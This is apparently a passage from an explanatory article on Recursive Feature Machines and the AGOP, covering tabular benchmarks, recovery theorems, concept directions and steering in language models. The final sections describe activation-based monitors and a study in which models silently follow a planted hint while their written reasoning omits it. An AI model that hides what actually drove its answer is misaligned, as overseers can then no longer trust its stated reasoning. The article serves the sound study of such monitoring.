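This helps with the earlier problem with the object and wall colours, where one AGOP for all the pictures hid effects that depended on the wall. In an artificial example, the target depends on columns 1, 3 and 5 when column 0 is positive, and on columns 9, 11 and 13 otherwise. A single RFM would mark all seven columns as relevant. xRFM split the data on column 0 and found the right three columns in each half. However, it splits only along directions the quick RFM is already sensitive to, and it doesn't split small tables at all.

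The method is accurate enough to be worth considering for real tables. Beaglehole and colleagues compared it on the TALENT benchmark with 31 other methods, including gradient-boosted decision trees, the standard choice for tables. It was the most accurate on the 100 regression datasets and ranked third on the 200 classification datasets. On 17 larger datasets, with 70,000 to 500,000 rows, it ranked first for regression and second for classification.

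The evidence for its explanations is weaker. The researchers inspected the AGOPs for four datasets and found the highlighted features sensible. For California house prices, the most important feature was longitude, which they link to the state's beaches and major cities tending to lie in the west. For predicting the main tree species at a location, the top features were elevation and the distances to roads and to places where fires had started. For taxi tips, the pickup location was important in one part of the data and less so in another.

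Longitude is an example of how a sensible feature can still be spurious. If longitude matters because it stands in for distance to the coast, a model that relies on it would get prices wrong on the east coast, where the sea is on the other side. The researchers didn't plant a leak or alter any columns to test these explanations, and they leave a comparison with other measures of importance to future work.

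An auditor also can't use xRFM to explain a different model. The output of a boosted-tree model is constant within each region of the input space and jumps at the boundaries, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and its AGOP is zero. Training xRFM on the same table would show which columns predict the label, but the boosted trees might rely on different columns.

### What the recovery theorems guarantee

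Two theoretical results from 2026 explain when the AGOP of a fitted predictor recovers the directions that the label depends on. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* assumes that the label is h(Ux) plus noise, where the r rows of U are directions in the d-dimensional input space. The gradient of h(Ux) is Uᵀ∇h, a combination of those rows, so the AGOP of the true function has non-zero eigenvalues only within the subspace they span.

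In practice we have only a fitted predictor, which may be poor. By the theorem, the top r eigenvectors of its AGOP still approach the right subspace as d grows, even while the prediction error remains large. Suppose the target is v·x + (v·x)³ for some direction v, with d = 1,000. Kernel regression needs on the order of d³ examples, or a billion, to predict accurately. Finding v from the AGOP takes on the order of d^(1+δ) examples for some δ between 0 and 1, which is about 32,000 if δ = 0.5.

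The theorem assumes that:

- each input coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others;
- h is a polynomial, and its low-degree part already involves all r directions;
- no single coordinate carries much of the subspace.

The last assumption excludes the debt collectors' letters. When the target depends on a single column, the theorem's error bound grows with d and guarantees nothing.

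Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, follow a linear RFM with c = 1/4 round by round. They mention an earlier result that covers targets with few relevant columns, though for an algorithm that uses fresh data in every round. Their own analysis assumes uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. With unlimited data, the relevant directions then stay fixed from the first round onwards, and only their weights change. If the true slope along a direction is s and the current fitted slope is f, the next one is approximately

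s × f / (f + λ)

With λ = 0.3, a direction whose true slope is 2 gets fitted slopes of 1.54, 1.67 and 1.70 in the first three rounds. A direction whose true slope is 0.2 gets 0.15, 0.07 and 0.04. Strong directions lose about λ from their slope, and directions with a true slope below λ shrink toward zero. The method would therefore keep a strong leak but lose a weak cause.

With n examples, the error in the learned matrix is at most of order √(d/n) in every round and doesn't build up, even though all rounds use the same data. The researchers also ran the algorithm on about a billion examples of English text with 20,000 input columns. After a two-hour pass through the data, ten rounds took a minute and a half, and the error fell roughly as 1/√n even though the inputs were correlated. The guarantee doesn't directly extend to correlated inputs, because the learned directions may then rotate from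 round to round.

Both theorems thus leave out the correlation between causes and spurious features that makes shortcuts possible. But even a theorem that allowed for it would not separate the two. Suppose the unpaid amount is the earlier debt plus normally distributed noise of variance 1, and the letters, suitably scaled, equal the unpaid amount plus noise of variance 0.25. The best prediction from both columns is then

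0.2 × debt + 0.8 × letters

An RFM that recovered this function perfectly would have an AGOP entry 16 times as large for the letters as for the debt. These entries would correctly show what predicts the label, but sending fewer letters still wouldn't make borrowers repay more.

### Whose gradients? RFMs on language models

Researchers began applying RFMs to language models in 2025, in work that *Science* published in 2026. They collect texts labeled for a concept, such as toxicity, and run them through the language model. At each layer, they train an RFM to predict the label from the activations. They use the top eigenvector of the RFM's AGOP as the concept's direction at that layer.

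This AGOP is computed from the small predictor, not the language model, so it shows which directions in the activations reveal the concept but not which ones the language model's answer depends on. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes such directions as a by-product of an algorithm for telling the labelled classes apart.

Suppose a layer has two activations. The first determines the language model's answer. The second tracks toxicity, but no later layer uses it. The AGOP of an RFM trained to detect toxicity would have the top eigenvector (0, 1). The AGOP of the language model's answer would have the top eigenvector (1, 0). The answer's mean squared slope along (0, 1) (the vᵀAv measure from the discussion of probes) would be zero.

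For monitoring, it is enough that a direction reveals the concept. The 2025 study combined the directions from all layers into one detector. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true cases found, for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Test set | RFM directions | Linear regression | Llama, asked directly | GPT-4o, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
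| Harmful agent tasks | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.426 | 0.127 |
| Toxic chat messages | 0.733 | 0.754 | 0.588 | 0.544 |
| Untruthful answers | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.892 | 0.899 |

On the first two test sets, detectors that read the activations do much better than a model asked to judge the text, although the comparison is somewhat unfair because the detectors learned from labelled examples. The AGOP itself contributes little here. Detectors based on RFM directions and those based on linear regression both average 0.80 across the three test sets and three language models.

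### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether the language model's output depends on a direction v by steering, which means adding εv to the activations while the model generates text. If the text then expresses the concept, the output responds to movement along v. For small changes at one layer, vᵀAv measures the average strength of this response, where A is the language model's own AGOP. Steering therefore provides evidence about the language model's dependence on v, which the small predictor's AGOP does not.

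However, a failure to steer proves little, because success can depend on which token's activations are used to find the direction. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tried to steer Llama-3.1-8B towards 512 concepts, including fears, moods and areas of expertise. They varied only the token, keeping the RFM and the training prompts the same. Switching from one formatting token near the end of the prompt to a token two places later lowered the success rate for fears from about 75% to about 10%, but raised it for moods from about 73% to about 99%. Choosing the token at each layer by how strongly it attended to the part of the prompt that named the concept raised overall success from 49% to 78%, and further changes raised it to about 95%.

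Successful steering is also limited as evidence of reliance. The added vector may be larger than any variation along v that occurs in ordinary use, and researchers often add it at every token and in most layers. The output can therefore change even if ordinary inputs hardly move the activations along v. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from the vector's size. Limiting the change along v to the range seen on real texts would bring the test closer to measuring reliance.

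### Spurious features in the training prompts

A concept direction can contain a spurious feature. To find the direction for a fear of marriage, Davarmanesh and colleagues asked the language model for its thoughts on general statements such as "Money can't buy happiness." Half of the prompts began with an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage, and the rest had no prefix.

The two halves differ in more than fear. The prompts with the prefix are also longer, place the statement later in the text, and all contain an instruction to play a role. Davarmanesh and colleagues warn that differences in the activations may come from features unrelated to the concept, such as position. Nothing in an RFM's training favors fear over these other differences.

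Suppose the RFM's first fit has a slope of 1 along a direction for fear of marriage and 2 along a direction for role-play, as in the loan example. If the two directions are correlated in the same way, further rounds will push the concept direction towards role-play for the same reason that they amplified the letters. Steering along the concept direction would still change the output, possibly by making the model speak as a character. Someone who checked only whether the output changed would take this as confirmation that the direction represents fear of marriage.

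Better control prompts would fix much of this. If the other half of the prompts asked the model to personify someone who is fond of marriage or afraid of heights, prompt length and role-play would no longer distinguish the two halves. Researchers could also compare the directions for many different fears, since any component they all share can't be specific to marriage.

### Hints as planted shortcuts

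Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, avoid the missing-prefix problem by comparing prompts that all contain the same kind of cue. They gave three small language models multiple-choice questions, each with and without a hint that favoured one option. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt's formatting. The hint works like a planted shortcut, and removing it shows whether the answer relied on it.

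They compared the model's answers to each question with and without the hint, and sorted the responses by whether the model switched to the hinted option, kept its original answer, or chose the hinted option both times. They then trained RFMs on the activations to predict these categories, leaving out responses whose written reasoning mentioned the hint.

Before the model had written any reasoning, the RFMs distinguished switched answers from the rest with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. When the task was only to tell switched answers from those that agreed with the hint anyway, they did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read the full reasoning. RFMs trained on the activations at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, although a stronger monitor might have closed the gap.

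A second experiment distinguishes between representing a hint and relying on it. For two of the three language models, RFMs could identify the option the hint had favoured with over 86% accuracy from the activations at the end of the reasoning, even when the final answer didn't follow the hint.

The RFMs that predict switching are more useful for finding shortcuts, because their labels record reliance. But their AGOPs still show only which features predict switching. A language model may be more likely to switch on questions that it finds hard, so a direction that encodes difficulty could predict the switch even if it is unrelated to the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their RFMs use and whether those features cause the switching, and they suggest steering as a next step.

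The same questions would also allow a direct test of the language model's own AGOP. One could compute the gradient, with respect to the activations, of the hinted option's logit minus the original answer's logit, then average the square of its component along the direction that reveals the hint. If this average measures reliance, it should be larger for questions on which the hint changed the model's answer than for those on which it did not.
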